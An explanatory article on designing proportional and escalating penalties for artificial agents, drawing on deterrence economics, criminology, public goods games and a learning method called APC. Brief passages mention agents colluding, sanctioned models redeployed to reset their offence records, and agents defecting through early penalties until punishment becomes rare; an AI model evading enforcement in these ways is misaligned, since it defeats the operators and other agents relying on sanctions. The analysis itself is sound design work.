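# Proportional and graduated sanctions among artificial agents

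## What a sanction among artificial agents is and how it can be scaled

Proportional and graduated sanctions are penalties whose size depends on how much harm a violation did, how often the offender has broken the rules before, or both. The idea has long been used in criminal law and in managing common pastures and fisheries. It is now a design problem in computing too, because many programs act on their own in environments they share with other programs. These programs are called artificial agents, and they include trading programs in one market and different companies' software assistants that draw on one database. An agent that takes more than its share or spreads false information may gain while the others bear the loss, so the people who run such systems set rules and penalties for breaking them.

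### Norms, violations and sanctions

A norm is a rule of conduct that the members of a group expect one another to follow but are able to break, and breaking it is a violation. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016), in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, define a sanction broadly as a negative or positive reaction to a violation or to compliance, which includes rewards as well as penalties. Work on penalty schedules needs only a narrower definition, in which a sanction is a penalty that the operator of a system, or another agent, imposes on an agent after a violation. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, study collusion, meaning undesired cooperation among agents, and argue that a sanction should make the expected payoff of colluding lower than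 the payoff of complying.

A sanction comes after a forbidden action, while prevention blocks the action before it takes effect. Older work on multi-agent systems calls prevention "regimentation". According to *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), regimentation makes bad behaviour impossible and reduces the agents' autonomy, whereas a sanction discourages the behaviour, like a fine.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) compared blocking crimes with sanctioning them in the same simulated town of ten agents. In one condition, the software refused every call to four "crime" tools (punching, intimidating, stealing and arson). In another, the software allowed the crimes, a victim or witness could report them, and a proven report led to a sanction. In an intermediate condition, the software allowed each type of crime up to a fixed limit and refused the rest.

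Prevention involves no penalty that could be adjusted, so a low number of violations under it is not evidence that penalties deter. Prevention also works only for some norms. The checks that Hyland-Wood and colleagues used can always determine which tool an agent called and how many times it had called that tool before, but not whether a message misleads its reader. Enforcing a norm against deception therefore still requires someone to judge the act and respond to it afterwards.

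### What a penalty consists of

The simplest sanction between programs is a deduction from reward, the number that a learning agent tries to increase. Idowu and colleagues describe a version with a look-back window, which also penalises the recent steps that led to the violation. A fine takes credits that the agent could have spent on something else, up to the agent's balance. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), one agent leads a group and fines the others. The amount deducted is the smaller of the penalty and the member's balance, so a larger fine has no effect on an agent that has no credits left.

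Other sanctions restrict what the agent can do. Idowu and colleagues list a lower trust score, which makes an agent less likely to be selected for valuable transactions, and the loss of capabilities such as a communication channel, shared memory or a software tool. A platform can also exclude an agent to different degrees, by confining it to a pool of low-value partners, shutting it out for a fixed time, or barring it permanently.

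These forms are hard to compare in size, and even a single form can vary in size depending on when it is applied. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, use removal as their sanction, which sets all of the agent's later rewards to zero. The later an agent is removed, the less reward it loses. In their 15-round simulations, an agent removed after round 3 loses twelve rounds of reward, while one removed after round 14 loses only one.

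Sanctions also serve two purposes, deterrence and containment. A sanction deters an agent when the agent refrains from a violation because it expects a penalty. Containment limits the harm an agent can do, whether or not the penalty changes its behaviour. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, and these rules rely on both. Slowing an agent down or suspending its privileges limits the damage even if the agent has no memory of the penalty. This makes experiments harder to interpret, because a suspended agent commits no violations during its suspension, whether or not it has learned anything.

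### The penalty schedule

A penalty schedule can be written as a function S(h, n) that gives the penalty, in credits for example, where h is the harm caused by the violation and n is the number of earlier violations by the same agent. A flat sanction ignores both inputs. A proportional sanction rises with h, an escalating sanction rises with n, and a combined schedule rises with both. The table applies four such schedules to a minor violation (h = 1) and a grave one (h = 5), each as a first offence (n = 0) and as a third (n = 2).

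| Schedule | S(h, n) | Minor, first | Minor, third | Grave, first | Grave, third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Proportional | 4h | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Escalating | 6(1 + n) | 6 | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| Combined | 2h(1 + n) | 2 | 6 | 10 | 30 |

If the four cases occur equally often, every schedule in the table takes 12 credits per sanction on average. The schedules therefore start out equally severe, and a difference in how agents behave would come from the schedule's shape. An experiment that compares a mild flat fine with a ladder ending in expulsion changes both shape and severity, so its result could be due to either.

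The term "graduated sanctions" comes from Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and it covers both kinds of scaling. In *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a table based on her 1990 work, the sanction depends on the seriousness and context of the offence, which is mainly scaling in h. In a later wording of the principle, sanctions start very low and become stronger if a user repeatedly breaks a rule, which is scaling in n. A designer who cites Ostrom for "graduated sanctions" may mean either.

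*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of such a rule in code. An agent named alice has three seconds to meet an obligation. If alice misses the deadline and is not in an emergency, the program creates a fine equal to X, a number taken from the situation that triggered the obligation. Under a further condition, a second agent, bob, then has two seconds to apply the fine, multiplied by a factor C. If bob fails to do so, the penalty is removal from the system. The fine is a proportional sanction where X measures damage, and the emergency clause is an example of Ostrom's "context". The program does not count alice's earlier failures.

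Scaling in h requires a measure of harm, which many experiments lack. The automated judge in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations scores an agent's conduct as 0 for no violation, 0.5 for an uncertain case and 1 for a clear violation. These scores measure certainty, so they don't distinguish a grave breach from a trivial one. Certainty could itself be a third input, and Idowu and colleagues suggest stiffer penalties for violations established with higher confidence. Scaling in n requires an identity that lasts. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can alter a sanctioned model slightly and redeploy it as a new one, which resets n to zero.

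### Three kinds of agent and how a penalty reaches them

The evidence on penalties among programs comes from three kinds of agent, and a penalty would have to reach each by a different route.

Rule-following simulated agents act on decision rules that a programmer wrote. A penalty affects such an agent's decisions only if the rules take it into account, for instance by multiplying the penalty by the chance of detection and subtracting the result from the gain. Many agent designs do not do this. Yan and colleagues review several whose programs filter out any action that would violate a norm, so sanctions cannot influence what those agents do. In evolutionary simulations, each agent keeps a fixed strategy and strategies with higher payoffs become more common, so a penalty changes the mix of strategies in the population without changing any individual agent. In both kinds of simulation, the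 response to penalties is an assumption of the model. Such simulations can show what follows from a schedule of sanctions if agents respond to it, but not whether real software would respond.

A reinforcement learning agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase its reward. A penalty is a negative number in that reward, and the learning procedure responds by making the penalised action less likely. This affects behaviour directly, but the agent must commit the violation and incur the penalty, usually many times, before its behaviour shifts. Penalties also stop having this effect when training ends, unless the agent keeps learning while in use.

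Language-model agents are programs in which a large language model chooses the actions, guided by a prompt and a recent history. How a penalty affects them is much less certain. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast them with older systems that store each new fact in an editable knowledge base. A language model uses a fact in its prompt only for the current session, and a lasting change requires costly retraining. A penalty therefore reaches the agent mostly as text. The operator can announce it in advance, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues did with the prompt "Every action is signed and recorded; a reported crime is always proven." The penalty can also appear afterwards in the agent's history, until newer entries replace it. Ye and Steinhardt keep the five most recent rounds in each agent's context, so a penalty from round 1 is no longer there by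 round 7.

A penalty may not influence such an agent even when the agent can see it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues observe that these agents act from a prompt and a profile rather than from interests of their own, so findings about people may not apply to them. Johnson's protocol accounts for forgetting by having the platform enforce each restriction itself and publish every agent's sanction status, where the agent or its human operator can look it up. A sanction can also work through the operator, who can repair or withdraw the agent after receiving notice of a suspension.

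### The public goods game

Many experiments on punishment, with people and with programs, use the public goods game. Each of N agents receives an endowment e and decides how much of it, cᵢ, to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r, larger than 1 but smaller than N, and divides the result equally. With C for the sum of all contributions, agent i earns

πᵢ = e − cᵢ + (r/N) · C

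Each token an agent contributes returns only r/N of a token to that agent, which is less than 1, so an agent earns the most by keeping all its tokens, whatever the others do. But the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything. An agent that keeps its tokens and still collects its share is a free rider. The norm is to contribute, and the shortfall in a contribution is a natural measure of h.

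A punishment stage follows in many versions. In the one that Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used with language-model agents, the endowment is 20 tokens and the multiplier is 1.6. Agents who have joined the group that allows sanctions receive a further 20 tokens for the second stage. Each token that an agent spends on punishment takes 3 tokens from its target. (Agents can also spend tokens on rewards, which the example below leaves out.)

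Suppose four agents play one round under these rules. Three contribute all 20 tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The pool of 60 grows to 96, and each agent receives 24. The contributors now have 24 tokens each and the free rider has 44. The second endowment raises these totals to 44 and 64. Each contributor then spends 2 tokens to punish the free rider, which loses 3 × 6 = 18. The contributors finish with 42 each and the free rider with 46.

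The free rider still finishes ahead of its neighbours, with 46 tokens to their 42. But it would have done better by contributing, since four full contributions give everyone 32 + 20 = 52 tokens, with nobody to punish. Whether the penalty gives it a reason to comply depends on how 46 compares with 52. The punishers also face a dilemma, because a contributor that left the punishing to the other two would have finished with 44 tokens instead of 42.

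The same arithmetic can determine how an agent learns. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), each update changes an agent's probability of contributing in proportion to re/N − e + (N − 1)δ, where δ is the deduction that each of the other agents makes from a non-contributor. In the round above, δ is 6 and the expression equals 8 − 20 + 18 = 6, which is the gap between 46 and 52. Because the result is positive, the agent becomes more likely to contribute.

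Versions of the game differ in who sets the penalty, and therefore in the schedule. Human players punish proportionally without being told to. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) found that people punished free riders more heavily the further they fell below the group's standard, even though punishing was costly and brought the punisher no material benefit. In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), each simulated punisher imposes the same fixed fine on every defector and loses a smaller amount itself. The fine doesn't vary with h or n, although the total rises with the number of punishers in the group. In *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), a study of learning agents on a network, the environment penalises the defector without taking anything from other agents. The penalty grows with the number of cooperating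 neighbours around the defector, which is a rough stand-in for harm.

Escalation is rarer in this game, and some designs make it impossible. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues shuffled the agents' identifiers every round, so a punisher could see how much another agent had just contributed but could not recognise a repeat offender.

### A shared data service

A simpler example, in which ten agents share a data service, illustrates the choice of schedule. The norm is a quota of requests per round, because requests above the quota slow the service for everyone else, and h measures this delay. The service fines violators in credits, which the agents also need to pay for their requests. It detects each violation with probability 0.25 and wrongly flags a compliant agent with probability 0.02 in each round.

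An agent that exceeds its quota once per round is thus fined in one round out of four on average, so the flat fine of 12 credits from the table costs it an expected 3 credits per violation. If all ten agents comply, the service still issues a false flag about once every five rounds. In the schedule, n is the number of violations on record, which can differ a good deal from the true number. Eight violations produce two entries on average, and a compliant agent can also acquire entries. Under the escalating schedule in the table, a first false flag costs that agent 6 credits and doubles its next fine to 12.

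The operator has to decide whether the fine S should rise with the delay h, the number of past offences n, both, or neither. A fixed fine requires no measure of delay and no record of past offences. A fine that depends on either is exposed to errors in that measure or record.

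## How large a penalty must be to deter

The data service's flat fine of 12 credits has an expected cost of 3 credits per violation, so an agent whose extra requests are worth 15 credits will keep making them and treat the fines as a running cost. The fine needed to stop it depends on how much the agent gains and how often the service catches it. Economists have studied this calculation for human offenders since the eighteenth century, and much of their reasoning applies to any agent that weighs gains against losses.

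### Fitting the penalty to the gain or to the harm

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offence as an ordinary choice under uncertainty. A person commits it if its expected utility is higher than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. With Y for the income from the offence, f for the penalty in money, p for the probability of conviction and U for the function that turns income into utility, the expected utility is

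EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

A rise in either p or f lowers it. For a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average income, U(Y) is simply Y and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Let g be the gain from the offence over the best lawful alternative. The offence pays if g is larger than pf, so a penalty deters only if

pf > g, or equivalently f > g/p

If the chance of detection is 0.25, the data service needs a fine above 60 credits to deter an agent that gains 15, and above 80 to deter one that gains 20. Jeremy Bentham made the same calculation in *The Rationale of Punishment*: if a crime brings in £10 and the chance of punishment is one in two, the penalty has to be £20 to match the profit. He also saw that a fixed fine fails to deter when the gain is large enough. Under Anglo-Saxon law, the fine for killing a peasant was 200 shillings, so an offender who stood to gain more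 had no reason to hold back.

Under this rule the enforcer has to know g, which varies from agent to agent and which no agent has a reason to reveal. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, set out an alternative that needs only the harm h and the detection probability:

f = h/p

The expected fine then equals the harm, and an agent breaks the rule only when it gains more than the others lose. Suppose the data service values the delay it measures at 5 credits for minor overuse and 40 for major overuse. With p at 0.25, the fines are 20 and 160. Polinsky and Shavell add any cost of collecting a fine to the fine itself, so a collection cost of 2 credits would raise the fines to 22 and 162.

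A penalty above g/p is meant to end violations, while a penalty of h/p deters only those that harm others more than they benefit the violator. Suppose an agent overruns its quota to finish an urgent job, gaining 15 credits and causing delays that lose others 5. The group is 10 credits better off, and the harm-based fine permits the violation. Critics have objected that such fines put offences up for sale. Becker accepted the description and replied that every penalty is a price, including a jail term, which is priced in months.

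Whether that is acceptable depends on the norm. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), George Stigler doubted that society places any positive value on what an offender gets out of murder or arson. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the offender's gain doesn't count, the case for higher penalties and more detection becomes stronger, possibly up to complete deterrence. A price suits a request quota well because the quota exists to manage congestion. For a norm against fraud or collusion, it makes more sense to start with a penalty equal to the largest gain an agent could plausibly make, divided by p.

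### The case for rare and very large fines

A risk-neutral violator responds only to the expected fine, pf. An expected fine of 5 credits can come from a fine of 20 at a detection rate of 25%, from 100 at 5%, or from 500 at 1%. Detection costs money, whereas raising the fine costs almost nothing. Becker concluded that with risk-neutral offenders the cheapest policy pushes p towards zero and raises f to compensate. Later writers, including Polinsky and Shavell, concluded that the fine should therefore be as large as possible, which means the offender's entire wealth.

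They also showed that the expected fine should then be somewhat less than the harm. When pf is close to h, the people who start violating after a small cut in detection gain almost as much as the harm they cause, so society loses almost nothing from the extra violations but still saves on enforcement.

Many scholars have found the maximal fine unrealistic. The simplest reason it fails is that a fine can't take more than the agent has. Suppose an agent holds 30 credits and would gain data worth 20 credits from major overuse. At a detection rate of 0.25, its expected loss is at most 7.5 credits, whether the posted fine is 160 or 16,000. A fine can deter an agent with balance w only if the detection rate p is greater than g/w, where g is the gain from overuse. In this case the detection rate must be above two thirds, and raising the fine can't lower that threshold.

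One remedy is to fine someone who has more money. Polinsky and Shavell discuss employees who harm others on a firm's behalf. If an employee is fined and can't pay in full, the firm and the employee together escape part of the penalty, so the firm should pay at least the unpaid part. The operator of a software agent is in the firm's position. The other remedy is a penalty other than money. For people that means prison, which Polinsky and Shavell would use only after the fine has reached its limit, because prison uses up society's resources while a fine only transfers them. Suspending an agent is similarly wasteful, because nobody gets the useful work it would have done.

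Risk aversion is another reason to set fines below the maximum. Take an agent with 100 credits whose utility is the square root of its balance. A fine of 20 at a detection rate of 0.25 lowers its expected utility by 0.26, and a fine of 100 at a rate of 0.05 lowers it by 0.50, although both cost 5 credits on average. The rare, large fine therefore deters this agent more. But agents with a strong reason to violate will do so anyway, and the service will flag some compliant agents by mistake. Both groups bear a risk that hurts them without benefiting anyone. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine for risk-averse people is generally below the maximum for this reason.

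Very large fines can also make punishment less likely. Becker mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme, and Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders may put more effort into hiding. In both cases, the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the probability of paying it) grows more slowly than the fine.

Shared monitoring is a reason to make fines rise with harm. The data service finds minor and major overuse in the same log, so it can't lower detection for one and keep it for the other. Suppose every agent holds 160 credits. If the service cuts p from 0.25 to 0.05, it can still deter minor overuse by raising the fine from 20 credits to 100. But the fine for major overuse is already 160 credits, the most an agent can pay, so its expected value drops from 40 credits to 8. The service therefore has to keep p high enough to deter the gravest violations,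 and at that p a fine of h/p is enough for lesser ones. Polinsky and Shavell show more generally that when one probability covers many acts, the best fine rises with harm until it reaches the offender's wealth.

Rare fines may also fail to deter agents that judge their risk from experience, because behaviour depends on the probability an agent perceives. An agent that violates five times in a row at a detection rate of 1% has a 95% chance of seeing no fine. At a detection rate of 25%, that chance falls to 24%. A language-model agent that sees only its last five rounds, like those in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, would usually see no evidence of a rare penalty unless its prompt included the penalty schedule.

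### Marginal deterrence

A penalty also affects which violation an agent chooses. The eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria observed in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that if two crimes of unequal harm carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from the more harmful one whenever it is more profitable. Bentham gave the example of burglars who face the same sentence for theft as for theft with murder, and so have a motive to kill the witness. He also pointed out that if stealing ten shillings carries the same penalty as stealing five, taking the second five adds no punishment. Stigler's example is a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000.

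Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser violation marginal deterrence. Let the minor violation have gain g₁ and fine f₁, and the major one g₂ and f₂. An agent that is going to commit one of them prefers the minor one only if

p(f₂ − f₁) > g₂ − g₁

Under a flat fine the left side is zero, so an agent that gains more from the major violation always prefers it. The next table applies this to an agent that gains 15 credits from minor overuse of the data service and 20 from major overuse, and can commit only one of the two. The probability of detection is 0.25, and the table leaves out the small chance of a false flag. The last column gives the agent's gain minus the harm to the others, which is 5 credits for minor overuse and 40 for major.

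| Fine for minor / major overuse | Agent's net from minor | Agent's net from major | Choice | Gain minus harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat: 12 / 12 | 12 | 17 | Major | −20 |
| Flat: 50 / 50 | 2.5 | 7.5 | Major | −20 |
| Flat: 90 / 90 | −7.5 | −2.5 | Neither | 0 |
| Harm-based: 20 / 160 | 10 | −20 | Minor | +10 |

No flat fine leads this agent to choose the minor violation. With a fine below 80 credits, it commits the major one, and with a fine above 80, it commits neither. A flat fine of 90 is the fair comparison because it equals the average of 20 and 160, which makes the two schedules equally severe if the service catches both kinds of overuse equally often. That fine stops this agent's major overuse, but it also blocks minor overuse that was worth more than it cost. It also fails to deter an agent that gains 30 credits from major overuse, since that agent would still net 7.5,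 whereas under the harm-based fines it would lose 10.

For the agent in the table, a gap of just over 20 credits between the two fines would have been enough, since its extra gain is 5 credits and 5/0.25 is 20. The harm-based gap of 140 credits is enough for every agent whose extra gain is smaller than the extra harm, and the service can set it without knowing any agent's gain. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about a polluter whose expected fine rises from $100 to $500 when it dumps five gallons instead of one.

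Marginal deterrence can conflict with deterring the lesser violation, especially where an agent's wealth limits the highest fine. If the agent in the table holds only 30 credits, it nets 12.5 from major overuse and prefers that to the 10 from minor overuse. The service can't raise the fine for major overuse, but it can lower the fine for minor overuse. If that fine is 8, the agent nets 13 from minor overuse and switches back to it, though other agents that had kept to their quotas may now exceed them slightly. Polinsky and Shavell find that, despite this drawback, the fine for the lesser act should be below h/p when offenders can choose between two acts and the graver one is underdeterred. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) concluded that expected penalties for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should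 be legal. For a quota, that would mean allowing agents to exceed the limit by a small amount.

An enforcer can also steer offenders toward smaller offences by making larger ones more likely to be detected. Stigler expected the state to pursue larger crimes more tenaciously. Similarly, the data service could inspect large bursts of requests more often than small ones, if it can tell them apart.

### What research on crime finds about certainty and severity

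A 10% rise in the probability p increases the expected penalty pf as much as a 10% rise in the penalty f. But in *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded from evidence about people that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment.

Nagin bases his conclusion about severity on five studies of imprisonment. One examined California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious felony brings a sentence of 25 years or more. People with two strikes had about 20% fewer arrests than comparable people with one, but the prison costs probably far exceeded the benefit. Another found that longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two more examined whether young people offend less once they reach the age at which adult courts and much heavier penalties apply, and neither found a convincing drop. The fifth was a randomised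 trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, in which the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin infers that penalties have diminishing returns, so that lengthening a short sentence has a material effect but lengthening a long one has little or none. An earlier review for economists, also called *Deterrence* (Nagin 2013), likewise reported at most a modest effect from lengthening already long sentences.

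The evidence that certainty deters comes mostly from policing. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which visible patrols do less to prevent, changed less. In a randomised experiment, police doubled their patrols at places with many crimes, and calls about crime there fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks most of this effect comes from officers whose presence discourages crimes before they happen, without an arrest or penalty. He also limits the finding to the certainty of apprehension, and the research does not show that a mandatory sentence after arrest deters anyone.

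A newer review by Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) objects that most research neglects how the three interact. The objection is reasonable, because a penalty of zero deters nobody even if it is certain, and a finding about 20-year sentences is weak evidence about small fines. A cleaner comparison would vary the probability of punishment and the sentence length while keeping their product constant. Durlauf and Nagin do this in theory, but few of the field studies come close to it.

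The competing explanations for why certainty deters people more than severity have different implications for programs. In Becker's framework, the pattern means that offenders like risk. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that longer prison terms add less deterrence per year, because the stigma comes with even a short stay and people discount distant years. Nagin stresses the informal costs of an arrest, such as censure by family and friends and lost social and economic standing, which people bear whatever the court decides. If p is the probability of being caught, f the formal penalty and s these informal costs, the expected cost of an offence is p(s + f). When s is four times as large as f, a 10% rise in p adds five times as much to the expected cost as a 10% rise in f.

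### Swift, certain and mild: the HOPE programme

Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) put these ideas into practice. Judge Steven Alm proposed it to reduce failures on probation. *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* (Pattavina, Long and colleagues, 2024) describes its core as immediate but short jail terms for violations. The early results, as summarised by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, were 55% fewer new arrests, 72% fewer positive drug tests, 61% fewer missed appointments, 53% fewer revocations of probation and 48% fewer days in custody. By 2015 the United States had 28 such programmes, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage*.

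A larger trial did not reproduce the main benefit. Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment*, randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers at four sites to a HOPE programme or to probation as usual. Arrests were largely similar in the two groups, and at two sites the HOPE group had more revocations. But the National Institute of Justice reports better compliance with some conditions of supervision and favourable effects on drug use after six and twelve months. Cowell, Barnosky and colleagues, in *Economic Evaluation of the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, followed 625 of the probationers for 24 months and found higher criminal justice costs under HOPE.

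The replication is strong evidence against expecting large gains from copying HOPE. It is weaker evidence about the effect of certainty alone, because the programme changed several things at once. Cowell and colleagues list close monitoring, frequent drug testing and readily available treatment alongside the swift sanctions. The comparison group was also supervised, in ways that differed across the four sites, so the trial measured what HOPE added to existing penalties.

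The extra revocations plausibly occurred because closer monitoring uncovers more violations, so penalties increase unless behaviour improves enough to offset this. This matters for software too. If the data service raised detection from 0.25 to 1 and left the fine for minor overuse at 20 credits, the expected fine would quadruple from 5 credits to 20. To keep it at 5, the service would have to cut the fine itself to 5.

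### What carries over to programs

Critics of Bentham's rules said that passion never calculates, and he replied that "in matters of importance every one calculates." Rule-following agents can literally calculate whether an offence is worth its penalty, and reinforcement learning agents learn to make a similar comparison from experience. It is less certain that language-model agents do so, and the test in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town bears directly on that question.

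Artificial agents' actions can often be logged cheaply, which removes the main reason for rare, large fines. Becker found that better detection technology lowers the optimal penalty, and he thought this might explain why punishments became milder as policing improved. Polinsky and Shavell show that if offenders are risk-averse and raising the detection rate costs nothing, the best policy is to catch everyone and charge exactly the harm. A data service that logs every request can come close to this, with fines of 5 and 40 credits instead of 20 and 160. Full detection also eases the problem of small balances. At a detection rate of 0.25, no fine could deter the agent with 30 credits from major overuse, but now it would lose all 30 for a gain of 20. Penalties can also follow within milliseconds, though this makes no difference to an agent that doesn't discount the future. None of this applies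 to violations that a log can't reveal, such as deception, where the detection rate may stay low.

Fear and stigma do not carry over to artificial agents, and neither does the extra weight that people give to being caught. For a risk-neutral agent with s equal to zero, certainty and severity are interchangeable again, and the remaining reasons to favor certainty are limited balances, shared monitoring and what an agent can learn from its own record. A platform can create an artificial s by lowering an agent's trust score after every proven violation, whatever the fine, but this deters only agents that consider future business.

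Prison deters people partly because it takes years from a limited life, and Polinsky and Shavell treat a life term as the maximum sentence. People also offend less as they age, even without a penalty. Nagin cites figures showing that released prisoners aged 40 or over had a rearrest rate for violent crime 56% lower than those aged 24 or under. A program has no fixed lifespan and does not mature with age. Its operator can save its state during a suspension of a thousand rounds and resume it afterwards, so the operator loses only the work the program would have done in that time. Near the end of an agent's run, exclusion takes almost nothing from it, so a penalty can deter only if it falls on an account or an operator that outlasts the run.

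## Learning agents under weak, proportionate and excessive penalties

A reinforcement learning agent can't apply Becker's condition, f > g/p, from the start, because it first acts more or less at random and learns the consequences of a violation only from experience. The effect of a penalty can then depend on who bears the burden of punishing and how early in training the penalty arrives, as well as on its size.

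### Fitting the penalty to the harm

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, each learning agent works out its own proportional penalties. The method, APC, gives every agent a neural network that scores how harmful another agent's action is, and a rule for deciding whether punishing is worth what the punisher loses by it.

To judge agent j, agent i feeds its network what it currently sees and what the remaining agents have just done. The network returns a probability for each action open to j. These probabilities rank harm and do not forecast what j will do, because training maximises

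J = E[−rᵢ + β · H(σ)]

where rᵢ is agent i's reward from the game, σ is the set of probabilities, and H(σ) is their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. The first term moves probability towards the actions that leave i worst off. On its own it would put everything on the single most harmful action, so the entropy term, with weight β, keeps some probability on lesser harms. Once this training has converged, the agent freezes the network and uses it as a fixed standard while learning how to play.

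An action a counts as a defection if its probability is higher than 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions j could have taken. The intensity of the punishment is then

w = σ(a) / max σ

and w is zero for every other action. Suppose j has four possible actions and the network gives them 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The threshold is 0.25, so the first action has intensity 1, the second 0.6, and the other two go unpunished. The target loses wδ and the punisher pays wc, where δ and c are the full penalty and its full cost.

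This schedule rises with harm and needs no outside measure of it, since each agent infers harm from its own losses. It therefore misses harm to third parties, because an action that hurts a neighbour but leaves i's reward unchanged gets no extra weight in i's network. Two modified games tested whether the penalty intensities match the seriousness of the offence. In a public goods game, agents that contributed nothing received the full penalty, those that contributed a tenth of their endowment received 79% of it, those that contributed a fifth received 70%, and full contributors received none. In a hunting game with three grades of selfish action, the intensities were 1, 0.54 and 0.36.

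The second part of APC sets the probability of punishing at all. The agent divides time into windows and records how often j defects in each one. It classes punishment in a window as ineffective if j's defection rate did not fall from the window before, or stayed within a small tolerance of its earlier average. (A rate that is already close to zero never counts as a failure.) In window m, the probability is

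p = 1 − K/(m − 1)

where K is the number of ineffective windows so far. The windows are numbered from 0, p starts at 1, and window 1 counts as effective by default. Against an opponent that always defects, p is therefore 1/2 in window 3, 1/3 in window 4 and 1/10 in window 11.

An escalating sanction would instead penalise this opponent more each time. The paper's overview describes the method as "the more frequent the defections, the harsher the punishment", but in the formulas the intensity depends only on the latest action, and persistent defection lowers the probability of punishment. If j never responds, each punishment reduces i's reward without changing j's behaviour. Punishing less often therefore makes sense for an agent guarding its own reward, but it leaves the group with no way to contain the worst offender, an agent that APC can't deter. It also gives an agent that understands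 the rule a reason to keep defecting through the early penalties until they become rare.

### Four games and what the scores leave out

The experiments used four games in which selfish play hurts the group. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins on a small grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. In the snowdrift game, clearing a pile of snow gives each of the four agents 6 points, but the agent that clears it loses 4. In the stag hunt, a hare is worth 1 point to a lone hunter, and a stag brings 10 shared points but requires at least two hunters. In the foraging game, a few of the twelve agents can take forbidden berries worth 4 points, but doing so permanently reduces the value of everyone's common berries from 3 points to 1.

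The full penalty was based on the offender's gain from defecting, as in Becker's condition, and only the gradations below it depended on harm. In the Coin Game the full penalty was 1.1 points, just above the 1 point that a stolen coin brings and well below the 2 points of harm it causes. In the stag hunt it was 0.4 points per punisher, so three punishers together take 1.2 points from an agent that has caught a 1-point hare.

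APC outperformed seven other learning methods in all four games. Four were general methods with a punishing action added, including plain independent learners and D3C, in which agents mix their rewards with those of others. The other three were built around punishment. D3C came close to APC in the Coin Game and the snowdrift game but did worse than plain independent learners at foraging. None of the seven used a flat penalty with the same expected value as APC's graded one, so the comparison does not show how much the grading contributed.

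An ablation test, which removes one part of a method at a time, addresses the question more directly. One version of APC used a randomly initialised network instead of the trained one, and another fixed the probability of punishing at 1.

| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full APC | 24.628 | 119.618 | 18.960 | 439.283 |
| Random severity network | 0.010 | 31.804 | 0.014 | 60.645 |
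| Probability fixed at 1 | 24.617 | 119.458 | 18.959 | 438.760 |

With a random network, agents still punish, but for arbitrary actions. The test shows that penalties must target the right actions, which would be equally true of a flat fine. A test of proportionality would have kept the trained network and set w to 1 for every defection. The Coin Game score of 0.01 is also ambiguous, because the agents may have kept collecting selfishly or stopped collecting. Two agents that take every coin regardless of colour average zero, since each coin earns 1 point and every second one takes 2 from the partner. A near-zero score is more informative in the stag hunt, where even a selfish hunter earns a point per hare. It suggests that arbitrary penalties deterred the agents from hunting almost entirely.

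The adaptive probability looks useless in the table because the scores count only rewards from the game itself and leave out both the penalties and the cost of imposing them. Since c equals δ in these games, every full punishment in the Coin Game takes 2.2 points from the pair without changing the score. Among APC agents this omission probably matters little, because they soon stop defecting and there is little to punish. The adaptive probability is meant to reduce wasted punishment, and it did so against opponents that followed fixed rules: full APC cut back, while the version with p fixed at 1 kept punishing at a high rate.

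### From too little to enough

The simplest test of penalty size in the same study used a public goods game with five agents, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3. Under the learning rule, contributing should spread once δ exceeds 0.1. In simulation, a δ of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every cost of punishing from 0 to 1.4. At a δ of 0.2, which should also have been enough, cooperation took hold only when punishing cost 0.4 or less.

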